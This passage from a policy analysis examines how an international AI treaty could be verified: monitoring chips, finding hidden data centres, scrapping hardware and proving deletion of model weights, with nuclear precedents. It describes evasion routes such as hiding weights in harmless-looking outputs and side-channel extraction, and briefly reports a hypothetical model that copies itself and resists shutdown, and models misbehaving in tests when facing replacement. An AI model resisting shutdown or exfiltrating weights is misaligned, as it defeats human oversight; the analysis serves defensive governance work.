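The order also differed from disarmament in purpose, since it was an export control and left American employees free to use the models. Other governments could see that the public service had stopped, but not whether anyone was still running the model in private. A withdrawal that other states could rely on would require inspectors to watch the chips, or the company to delete every copy of the weights.

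### Checking what declared chips are doing

The MIRI draft would give inspectors continuous access to the declared facilities. Perimeter checks would not be enough. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a former missile plant, and sometimes X-ray them, but could not enter the plant. Readings of power, heat and network traffic from outside a data centre would give similarly indirect evidence. Scher and colleagues think real assurance would probably need some combination of inspectors inside the facilities, tamper-proof cameras and monitoring devices on the chips themselves.

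The operators would also have to declare what their chips had been doing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to check that the results matched. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, but only three include rerunning declared work.

Software can already recognise AI training when the operator cooperates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs for software that uses signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises training as something else. No published study gives the false-alarm rate for power readings alone.

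Counting the operations on each chip would be a more direct way to enforce a FLOP limit. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they were designed for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough. If a treaty came into force tomorrow, human inspectors would have to do most of the checking until sometime in the 2030s.

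Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared facilities. If inspectors can't settle a doubt, the operator can cut the power to the whole building, and the inspectors can easily confirm that the chips are off. The draft agreement has the same rule. It works well as long as the host state cooperates, but foreign inspectors cannot make a government turn off its own data centre. They can report the refusal, which at least warns other states.

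Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to detect the training of a new model than to confirm that an existing one is not being used for something dangerous, such as AI research. This is a problem for any agreement to withdraw a model, since the same chips could run the banned model one hour and a permitted one the next. Use in military and intelligence data centres would also be especially hard to check. The draft would allow less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks there, though a rival would probably worry about those sites most.

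### Finding chips that nobody declared

Even perfect monitoring of declared chips would not reveal hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, two of which contain no measures for finding hidden chips. They think verification would fail first at finding them, because a small data centre looks much like any other building.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | What an outsider might notice |
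|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, as it all fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellites can usually find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world use more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of these.

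The figure of 10,000 depends on a single open-source study, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better. It also holds only if nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state could conceal a site of 10,000, and that concealing even one of 100,000 would be difficult but not impossible.

The smallest cluster that the MIRI draft would register is 1/625 the size of a site that satellites can reliably find. Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and police powers to find clusters that small. These methods should work against a company hiding chips from its government, but they are much weaker if the government itself is hiding the chips, because it controls the police and the records.

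How much a hidden site matters depends on how long it would take to train a significant model. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in the earlier examples, a hidden site with 100,000 chips could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 58 days. A site with 10,000 chips would need about 580 days, which gives other states a fair chance of finding it. But if training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after two years the smaller site could train an equally capable model in about 64 days. Limits on research therefore help to give inspectors enough time to find hidden sites, as well as keeping the cap effective.

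Sales records narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million chips is still enough for several very large secret sites.

The search for hidden chips may only need to succeed once. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, and only three companies make the special memory these chips need, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared facility. A hidden stock would then get no new chips, and because AI chips typically work for only a few years, it would become less useful over time, although better methods would partly make up for that.

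### Scrapping chips, and the warships of 1922

The MIRI draft does not require states to destroy working chips. It treats broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and it bans the resale of their parts unless the technical body allows it. Scher and colleagues considered the destruction of working chips, which would force a state that broke the agreement to make new ones first, but they were not convinced that the extra delay was worth losing the chips' benefits.

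The growing stock of chips is an argument for at least some scrapping. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the weaker country secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months. These figures come from assumptions, not measurements, but the mechanism is convincing, because each new data centre gives the other side less time to react to cheating.

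If the stock of chips doubles every six months, destroying half of them would undo only six months of growth. Production would also have to slow, and the MIRI draft would allow the Executive Council to limit the number of new chips each year.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for scrapping weapons to get down to an agreed limit. It limited the warship tonnage of the British Empire, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. The limits were below what they already had, so the naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships, the largest warships of the time. The treaty listed them by name. The parties also gave one another inventories of their capital ships and promised to announce any replacements.

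Listing the ships by name left little to argue about, because a battleship is hard to hide or to confuse with another. A similar list for AI would use chip serial numbers, which the MIRI register would collect anyway. But it could run to millions of entries, and each chip is small enough to carry. A more practical list might name whole data centres, starting with those that companies built for the largest training runs, so that inspectors could watch the destruction at a limited number of places. Inspectors have done something similar under the Chemical Weapons Convention, verifying the destruction of most of the 97 production facilities that states have declared.

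States would also have to agree on how much each should scrap. The United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China, and would still have five times as much if each destroyed half. If the agreement set a common ceiling instead, the United States would have to scrap far more than China, and most of what it scrapped would belong to private companies. Scher and colleagues point out that under the US Constitution the government can take private property for public use but has to pay for it.

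Verified shutdown would be a cheaper step. Inspectors would confirm that the chips in a building were off and then keep monitoring the building. The owner would lose the income but not the hardware, and the state could turn the chips back on as soon as it expelled the inspectors.

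## Destroying model weights

Even after inspectors confirm that a data centre is off, the models stored in it remain intact. A state that wanted to give up its existing models could go further and destroy their weights, which looks like the closest equivalent to dismantling warheads. A company can delete a file in seconds, but it would be hard to show another government that no copy had survived.

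### Where copies come from

A frontier model exists in many copies before its developer has finished it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that developers usually train with many instances of the weights on different chips. They also save numerous checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, so that they don't lose weeks of work to a fault. More copies are made once the model is in use.

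| Copy | Why it exists | How an inspector might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Training replicas | Groups of chips work on different data at once | Visit the chips, whose working memory empties when the power goes off |
| Checkpoints | Restarting after a fault, comparing versions | Search the developer's storage |
| Deployment servers | Answering many users at the same time | Ask for the list of servers and check it |
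| Backups | Protection against fire, mistakes and attacks | Read backup logs and storage contracts |
| Partners' copies | Cloud sales, safety testing, government use | Read licence agreements, then search the partners |
| Stolen copies | Theft by spies, criminals or staff | Often impossible, as the owner may not know |

The weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, total about 1 terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes.

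Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The MIRI draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 have 1,280 gigabytes, just enough for a 1-terabyte model. Someone who kept a copy of the weights could therefore run such a model without owning a cluster that the treaty would require them to declare.

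Failing to destroy one copy of a model's weights is much more serious than failing to destroy one warhead, because a single copy preserves the whole capability, while a state that destroyed 3,699 of 3,700 warheads would have only one left.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem. Under the right conditions, a model's owner can prove that it has erased a particular copy, but it has no way to prove that there are no others. Once other states know that the model exists, the owner may therefore be unable to convince them that every copy is gone, even when that is true.

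### Proving that a device is empty

Computer scientists worked out how to prove erasure for a humbler purpose, which was clearing malware from cheap devices such as sensors. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed a method that works as follows:

1. The inspector generates random data exactly as large as the device's memory and sends it.
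2. The device writes this data over everything it holds.
3. The device sends the data back.
4. The inspector checks that nothing has changed.

Random data can't be compressed, so a device can only return it all by giving up its whole memory to storing it. Suppose the memory holds *n* bits and the device secretly keeps *k* bits of its old contents. It then has *n* − *k* bits in which to store the inspector's data. With those it can tell apart at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ messages that the inspector might have sent, so its chance of sending back the right one is at most

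2ⁿ⁻ᵏ ÷ 2ⁿ = 2⁻ᵏ

If it kept only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, it would succeed less than once in 10³⁰ attempts, however much computing power it had.

Sending the full contents in both directions is slow. In a quicker version, the device returns a short code calculated from the data. The last part of the data to arrive is the key for this calculation, so the device can't start until it has received everything. Other researchers have the inspector send a short starting value, which the device must use in a long calculation that fills its memory. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven such methods on three small devices with between 138 and 440 kilobytes of memory. All seven were feasible, although the slower devices took several seconds. A terabyte is more than two million times the size of the largest of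 these memories, but connections in data centres are also much faster, so size may not be the main obstacle.

Perito and Tsudik's assumptions are a bigger problem. They assume that the inspector knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has altered its hardware, and that it gets no outside help during the test. These assumptions are reasonable against a virus but much less so against a government that owns the building where the device is kept. Perito and Tsudik themselves note that software checks can't in general withstand changes to the hardware.

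Researchers have done most to relax the assumption that the device gets no outside help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) explains that a device can trivially defeat the proof if it can hand the work to another machine. The paper's methods require only that communication with the helper be relatively slow. The inspector asks a series of quick questions and times the answers, so a device that consulted a distant helper would reply too late. Gil-Pons and colleagues give an example with 71 timed questions and 8 kilobytes of memory. It guarantees that 90 per cent of the memory is clear, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheating device passes.

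In a data centre, the device being checked could get help from the next machine in the rack over a very fast cable. Inspectors would probably have to fill every device with data at the same moment, or the operator could move the weights from machine to machine ahead of the check.

Gil-Pons and colleagues also distinguish their kind of erasure from permanent destruction, which has to withstand forensic recovery by someone who has the device. The simplest way to destroy stored weights is to shred the drives while inspectors watch. The drives are lost, but they are much cheaper than AI chips.

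### The storage that nobody declared

Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only the devices that the inspector tests. Under the formal definition in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), the inspector and the device must at some moment hold the same data, which must be as large as all the device's writable memory. A sensor's manufacturer publishes that size, but for a country it would be the total capacity of every drive, tape, phone and laptop within its borders, plus any storage it keeps abroad.

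Suppose a company declares 100 petabytes of storage and proves that none of it contains the weights. Inspectors could still miss a complete copy on an undeclared 1-terabyte drive in somebody's desk, because the drive's capacity is only one part in 100,000 of the declared storage.

Encryption would leave less to destroy. If all stored copies were encrypted with the same key, destroying that key would make them useless at once, including any stolen ones. If several governments held shares of the key, as in MacAskill's design, enough of them could destroy it by destroying their shares. But somebody may have copied the whole key, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper, or taken an unencrypted copy of the weights from the chips that ran the model.

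Guarding those chips may not be enough either. Barnett warns that even with tamper-proof logs throughout training, someone might extract the weights through a side channel, a physical trace such as power use that reveals what a chip is calculating. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief, because the developer has the hardware.

### How inspectors checked South Africa's uranium

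South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up. It had completed six devices and part of a seventh. Its case is the closest precedent for a state proving that it had kept nothing back, which was difficult because the weapons were already gone when inspectors arrived.

President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling in February 1990. Technicians melted down the highly enriched uranium, and the last of it went back to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation in September 1991, two months after South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the dismantling committee, records that de Klerk also appointed a retired academic to audit the work. The government kept all of this secret until March 1993, so the IAEA inspectors who came in November 1991 began by checking a list of uranium without being officially told that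 some of it had been inside bombs.

They relied on the fact that an enrichment plant doesn't create uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb. It only concentrates it in one stream and leaves less in the other:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in enriched product + uranium-235 in depleted leftovers + losses

If a state hides some of its enriched uranium, the right-hand side comes out too small. Checking this requires years of records. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), safeguards agreements require plants to keep records for only five years, but many of the South African records went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors found the first batch of records insufficient and obtained more, including the plant's electricity consumption since 1980.

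The uranium accounts did not balance at first. The plant's managers had measured the enriched uranium well, but not the depleted uranium, which had little financial value. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported a year later, after the team had made four more visits, that the discrepancy had shrunk substantially. The team had studied many thousands of records, as well as technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant. It also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, given its shutdowns, and the result was consistent with what South Africa had declared.

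The detailed records were important because the plant had produced less weapon-grade uranium than expected. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) attributes the shortfall to operating problems. An outsider who knew only the plant's design would probably have concluded that South Africa was hiding some of the material.

A second set of records covered the weapons themselves. Inspectors compared the log book for each completed weapon with handwritten lists of the parts that technicians had removed, and matched the identification numbers on parts that still existed. However, nobody had recorded the dismantling of the demonstration device or the early experimental ones. In its 1992 report, the team said it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, which is weaker than finding that it was complete.

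*A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) describes two problems that would recur with AI. IAEA staff are not supposed to learn bomb design through their work, so Kelley was the only team member who could examine the designs. Confirming that a file is a frontier model would raise a similar problem, because any inspector able to open the file could copy it. The IAEA also kept the detailed findings to itself and then lost most of them. Some turned up in 2008, and a file clerk destroyed them in 2009.

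### Whether training logs could play the same part

Uranium accounting works because uranium can't be copied, so any uranium in a hidden bomb must be missing from somewhere else in the accounts. Copying a model takes nothing away from the original, so a hidden copy doesn't create a shortfall that inspectors could find.

Training logs could still help with the narrower question of which models a state has made. If inspectors reran samples of the logged work, secret training would show up as unexplained chip time. This method is similar to estimating how much the South African plant could have produced. It would put an upper limit on the number of large models, but not on the number of copies.

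Logging everything that leaves the building would come closer to a uranium balance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that tap every wire carrying information in or out of a data centre. The devices compute a hash of all the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor who later became suspicious could demand the original data for any fingerprint, and a secure facility would check it without revealing it to the other side. The operator couldn't substitute innocent data, because the fingerprint wouldn't match.

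Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design uses passive splitters in the optical cables, so neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. A separate gateway would block subtler leaks, such as messages hidden in the timing of the traffic. Guards and searches would still have to stop people from carrying out drives.

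*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a cluster's operator could also smuggle out a real model by encoding it in outputs that look harmless. Suppose a data centre sends its customers 40 megabytes of text a second, or about 3.5 terabytes a day. Someone who managed to hide data in 1 per cent of that text could get a 1-terabyte model out in about 29 days. An auditor would have a month's traffic to search, but would have to know what to look for.

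Fingerprints would solve part of the problem Kelley faced. If the log contained the fingerprint of the finished weights, an inspector could check that the file awaiting destruction was not a decoy by comparing its fingerprint with the logged one, without opening the file.

None of this can be done retroactively, because the logging has to start before the first training step, and Barnett points out that weights may have leaked before anyone begins watching. South Africa had kept its production records for its own purposes, and faking fifteen years of consistent plant logs and electricity data would have been very difficult. A company can edit ordinary computer logs much more easily unless another party has held the fingerprints all along. Verified deletion might become plausible for a future model that stays in a monitored building from the start of training until it is deleted, but it probably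 isn't feasible for models that companies have already trained.

South Africa also wanted the inspectors to succeed. By 1989 the threats on its borders had eased, and Stumpf says the weapons were no longer needed and might even be a liability. He contrasts South Africa's openness with the formal inspections in Iraq and North Korea, which easily became confrontational. A state that deleted its models under pressure from a rival would have less reason to help inspectors.

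### Models that anyone can download

Nobody can recall the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so a state that deleted its own models could still use these. That state would still have highly capable AI, since Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026.

If the leading states deleted every closed model, their companies could download the best open ones the same day and would lose roughly four months of progress. The actual loss may be larger, since a model that scores well on tests can be less useful in practice. Deletion would also remove any ability that only the closed models had, such as skill at cyberattacks. But open models would probably gain that ability within months unless developers stopped publishing them, so an agreement to delete would also need to ban new releases.

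If the leading states deleted their model weights, they would fall back to the open models that everyone can download. The gap between their models and those of other states would nearly disappear, but the leaders would still have far more chips for running and improving the open models.

A release to a limited group would be only slightly easier to reverse. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the weights spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that they had succeeded. He also considers a future model that could copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down. He cites a RAND report on countermeasures as extreme as shutting down the global internet, and thinks even those might fail. He therefore wants governments to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models.

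### Weakening or watching a model instead

A state could keep a model and try to remove only its dangerous knowledge through a technique called unlearning. Developers train the model further so that it does badly on a chosen subject, such as making pathogens, while keeping its other abilities. This would appeal to governments because banks and hospitals could keep using the model.

Unlearning produces a new file, so the original still has to be erased. It is also hard to confirm, because a tester who fails to get dangerous answers can't tell whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach. Researchers have often brought back supposedly removed knowledge with a little further training. One of the tests of "destruction" used by the team in South Africa was whether anyone could restore an item faster or more cheaply than they could rebuild it. Unlearning fails that test if a few days of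 extra training can undo it, since training a new model would take months.

Monitoring would leave the weights in place and control how they are used. Inspectors would check that chips run only approved models, or look for prohibited work such as designing biological weapons. This would be easiest in the closely guarded data centres that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes. Monitoring is more practical than proving deletion because it requires the owner to account for the copies it has, although a stolen copy would defeat both. But dangerous models can run on very few chips, so governments would have to supervise even small clusters, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

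If the chips were verifiably shut down, it wouldn't matter how many copies of a model the building contained. Barnett treats a shutdown as a last resort because it also ends every harmless use of the chips.

If a company trained a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett would want governments to monitor what the company ran and keep watching for leaks of the weights. Deleting the weights wouldn't save much of this effort, because nobody could verify the deletion and the monitoring would have to continue.

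### Reasons to keep the weights

If two states agreed to destroy their models but could not check each other, an honest state would have to retrain its models to get them back, while a cheating rival would only have to copy a file. Fear of this would encourage both to secretly keep some weights. The danger is smaller when good open models are available, because the cheat's advantage is then only the difference between its hidden model and the best public one.

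Deletion also destroys evidence. If a model has helped with an attack or behaved dangerously, investigators may want to test it and examine its weights to find out why. Scientists studying how AI has changed also need old models, as do customers who have built their work around one.

Anthropic gave several of these reasons in November 2025, when it promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of any it used significantly inside the company from then on. The promise lasts at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also said that its models had behaved badly in some tests when they faced replacement, and that models might have interests that matter morally, although it was very unsure about this. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 makes an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement, which would presumably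 include a treaty written into US law.

Governments could try to satisfy both sides by keeping one encrypted copy in a guarded archive, destroying all the others, and dividing the key among themselves. Researchers could then study the model by agreement. This would resemble the American practice of storing the plutonium cores of dismantled warheads, and the model could be used again as soon as enough governments agreed to combine their shares of the key.

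## Whether the knowledge can be given up

If a state scrapped its chips and deleted its models, its researchers would still know how to build new ones. People often say that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented either. One group of prominent American defence scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire. If they are right, a state that disarms will always keep the ability to rebuild what it gave up.

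Two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh think this is largely wrong. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue in three steps:

1. Building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as the explicit kind that people can store in documents and computer files.
2. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person. It fades without practice, and dies out if the people who have it train no successors.
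3. If every state stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent them, because the surviving diagrams and parts would not be enough to copy from.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that widely copied textbook knowledge, including physics, will last, short of a social catastrophe. They compare the knowledge that could be lost to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain. They claim only that losing it would make nuclear weapons hard to build again, not impossible.

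### Evidence from the bomb builders

The first step of the argument rests partly on how badly the original designers underestimated their task. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which includes a version of the argument written with Spinardi, traces much of this growth to practical problems. For example, the staff had to cast high explosives without cracks or bubbles and detonate them at almost the same instant at every point.

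After forty more years of work, weapons design still could not be reduced to a set of instructions. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but one said the programs explained 95 per cent of the physics at best and sometimes only 50 per cent. Another had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and given up. New designers needed about five years to become useful. One interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

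Some of these people had a motive to exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, because they wanted to keep nuclear testing and could argue that their judgement depended on it. But neither the computer specialists nor the minority at the laboratories who favoured a test ban denied that tacit knowledge mattered.

The third kind of evidence comes from other countries' bomb programmes. If written knowledge were enough to build a bomb, a state that obtained a good description of a working one should have been able to copy it quickly.

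| Programme | Started | First test | Years | Help with weapon design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Shredded but legible Soviet papers |

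The Soviet and British teams both set out to copy the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people for his first design centre. Officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work. The British had more than twenty people who had been at Los Alamos, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. They changed the core of the design twice and filled gaps between the explosive blocks with adhesive tape.

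Pakistan's case is similar, if American officials were right that China gave it the design of a bomb China had already tested. Pakistan still took several years to master the design.

The years in the table are weaker evidence than they appear, as MacKenzie and Spinardi admit. Every one of these states also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took most of the money and labour, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Britain also had fewer resources than the United States and gave the work less priority. The better evidence is that the teams were repeatedly held up by problems such as casting, machining and timing, which the documents had not solved.

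### Fogbank

The best-known case of a government losing such knowledge is Fogbank, the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. Outside experts think it is a foam. The U.S. government made it in the 1980s, closed the plant, and decided in 2000 to make it again in order to refurbish the warheads, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

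When the time came to refurbish a nuclear warhead, the US agency responsible no longer knew how to make some of its parts. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left, according to an official finding quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2009 that the agency had spent $69 million on the production problems and that the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008.

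A 2009 article in the Los Alamos laboratory's journal explained one of the causes. Modern cleaning methods removed an essential impurity from the raw material. The original workers had not known they were relying on it, so they could not have written it down, however careful their records were.

How much of the delay came from lost skill is open to dispute. A commentary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and bad management contributed at least as much, and noted that people who wanted new weapons and factories were using the story to make their case. The agency said that retirements had complicated the work. In answers reproduced by the center, it added that it had solved every problem and that the new material was as good as the old, or better.

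The Fogbank case supports the claim that skills decay without practice, and shows that this can happen within 10 to 20 years inside an organisation that still employs thousands of weapons specialists. But the effect can be limited, since a rich state that still had its laboratories, samples of the material and a reason to hurry recovered the skill in a few years.

### Why later builders found it easier

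The strongest evidence that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented is that later programmes succeeded. France and China had little or no contact with anyone who had designed a working bomb, and neither did the Soviet Union apart from its spy's papers. Yet the first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have worked. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to all the written records of Los Alamos, but its first two tests, in 1953, failed, partly because it had chosen to try something new. Skilled people can apparently recreate tacit knowledge fairly reliably if they stay close to a design that is known to work.

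Merely knowing that something works also saves effort. In 1945 the US government published an official history of its bomb project, which disclosed that both uranium and plutonium had served as explosives. Soviet planners could then concentrate on plutonium first without fearing that it was the wrong choice. The British test in 1952 persuaded people in France that the bomb was not only for superpowers. Three of the four states that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so in less time than the Americans had taken.

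MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that nuclear power stations and the makers of armour-piercing weapons train people in some of the same skills, and that builders might get by with a cruder bomb. Theodore Taylor, who had designed weapons at Los Alamos, once claimed that someone with enough plutonium could shape the explosive around kitchen mixing bowls, although he later signed a more cautious analysis. In the 1960s Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons background to design a bomb from unclassified information. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how they did it. But they only had to produce a design, and the practical problems in the other programmes mostly arose in the workshop.

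Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear weapon suggests that buying equipment does not make up for a lack of skill. Before 1991 Iraq bought vacuum furnaces, a press suitable for making explosive lenses, high-speed cameras and relevant computer programs, mostly from Western companies. It still had no working weapon after about fifteen years. An Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 explains part of the delay, but inspectors also found a shortage of skilled people.

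These objections still allow a smaller claim, that a long halt would slow rearmament. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this effect to friction. The delay would be useful if other states were watching. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, likewise stresses that the time it takes to acquire such skill gives others time to respond.

Forgetting may not be necessary. Common Dreams' *Not stuck with nuclear weapons* points out that societies often abandon useless or dangerous technologies without forgetting how they work. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, which also involves its materials, its institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons. Both approaches depend on states no longer wanting the technology, which is hard to imagine for AI while businesses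 and armed forces are finding more uses for it.

### What AI researchers keep in their heads

The knowledge behind AI is much more public than the knowledge behind the bomb ever was. Researchers publish papers, and many companies release code, weights and training recipes. A recipe gives the mix of data, the size of the model, the order of the training stages and hundreds of smaller settings. Code is also more complete than a bomb blueprint, because a training program will run on any suitable computer, while a bomb still has to be built from its blueprint.

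People still know a good deal that the code leaves out, such as which of fifty promising ideas is worth an expensive test, whether a result on a small model is likely to hold on a large one, and what to do when a run on thousands of chips starts to go wrong in its third week. Meta gave a rare view of this work in 2022, when it published the engineers' logbook for a large language model called OPT-175B. The engineers restarted training manually at least 35 times in about two months, according to the accompanying paper. Anyone who reads the logbook can learn what they did, but probably not how to recognise a fault that nobody has seen before.

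AI researchers can replace this kind of knowledge faster than bomb designers could. A nuclear test was rare, expensive and politically sensitive, and it destroyed the instruments nearest to the explosion. An AI researcher can run a small experiment overnight and look at every number in it. The exception is training at the largest scale, which few people get to practise, so a ban on large runs would erode that skill first. However, any data centres still serving customers would keep many engineers in practice at running large clusters, much as nuclear power stations preserve some of the skills needed for bombs.

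Two generations is also a long time in this field. Most of the methods behind current models are less than ten years old, and nearly everyone who developed them is still working. A five-year halt might leave these people out of practice, but they would still remember the methods.

### How many people matter

The estimates of how many people hold the important knowledge run from under 150 to tens of thousands, because they count different things.

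| Figure | Whom it counts | Whom it leaves out or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Under 150 | People whom one laboratory head would trust with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model | Leaves out the engineers and data specialists they would need |
| About 5,000 | Technical researchers at the leading companies | Leaves out universities, small companies and secret state projects |
| About 70,000 | People who attend the top AI conferences | Adds students and specialists in narrow applications, and may count some people twice |

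The smallest figure comes from a 2025 interview with David Luan, who was then running Amazon's research laboratory for artificial general intelligence. It is one person's judgement about whom he would trust. If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, cites the figure in the notes to a draft treaty. The other two figures come from Scher and colleagues.

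The American bomb programme had a similarly small group at its centre, about fifty designers in the late 1980s. But the Los Alamos plan for 43 people shows the danger of counting only the central group. A state that persuaded all 150 of Luan's candidates to retire would still have thousands of people who had worked beside them. Most of them would probably need months or a few years of practice on large training runs to take over.

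The small figure is more useful to inspectors. Barnett suggests that because so few people can advance the frontier, a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. There was a similar case in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to warn Stalin.

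### How quickly others copied reasoning models

Reasoning models are a recent test of whether keeping a method secret protects it. These language models are trained to work through many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that the model improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It kept the details of the training secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

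In January 2025, four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's finished o1 model on many of the tests DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper explaining the method. Early that year, Muennighoff and colleagues, a group led from Stanford, showed that reasoning could be added to an existing model with very little training. They trained an open model for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, using 1,000 worked solutions produced by one of Google's reasoning models. The resulting model beat o1-preview on some competition mathematics problems.

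Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster that the MIRI draft treaty would leave unregistered. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 26 minutes, 1/400 of the amount the draft would allow without monitoring.

As with the bomb, knowing that the method worked helped competitors a great deal. They learned where to look from OpenAI's short description, as readers of the American official history had in 1945. But the reproduction is weaker evidence of what beginners could do, because DeepSeek already had an expert staff, thousands of chips and a strong model of its own. The Stanford experiment relied on two companies' finished models, without which its 1,000 examples would have been almost useless.

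Tacit knowledge may still be important in AI, but the case suggests that enough people in several countries already have it, and that a new idea takes only a few months to spread among them. A state that gave up its knowledge alone would permanently lose its lead while others continued. Even if the two leading states halted together, they would still have to deal with researchers elsewhere.

### Skill in a file

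MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. That was reasonable in 1996, when programmers mostly had to write down the rules a machine would follow. But a model trained on millions of examples of code, papers and experiments can pick up a skill that nobody has ever stated as a rule.

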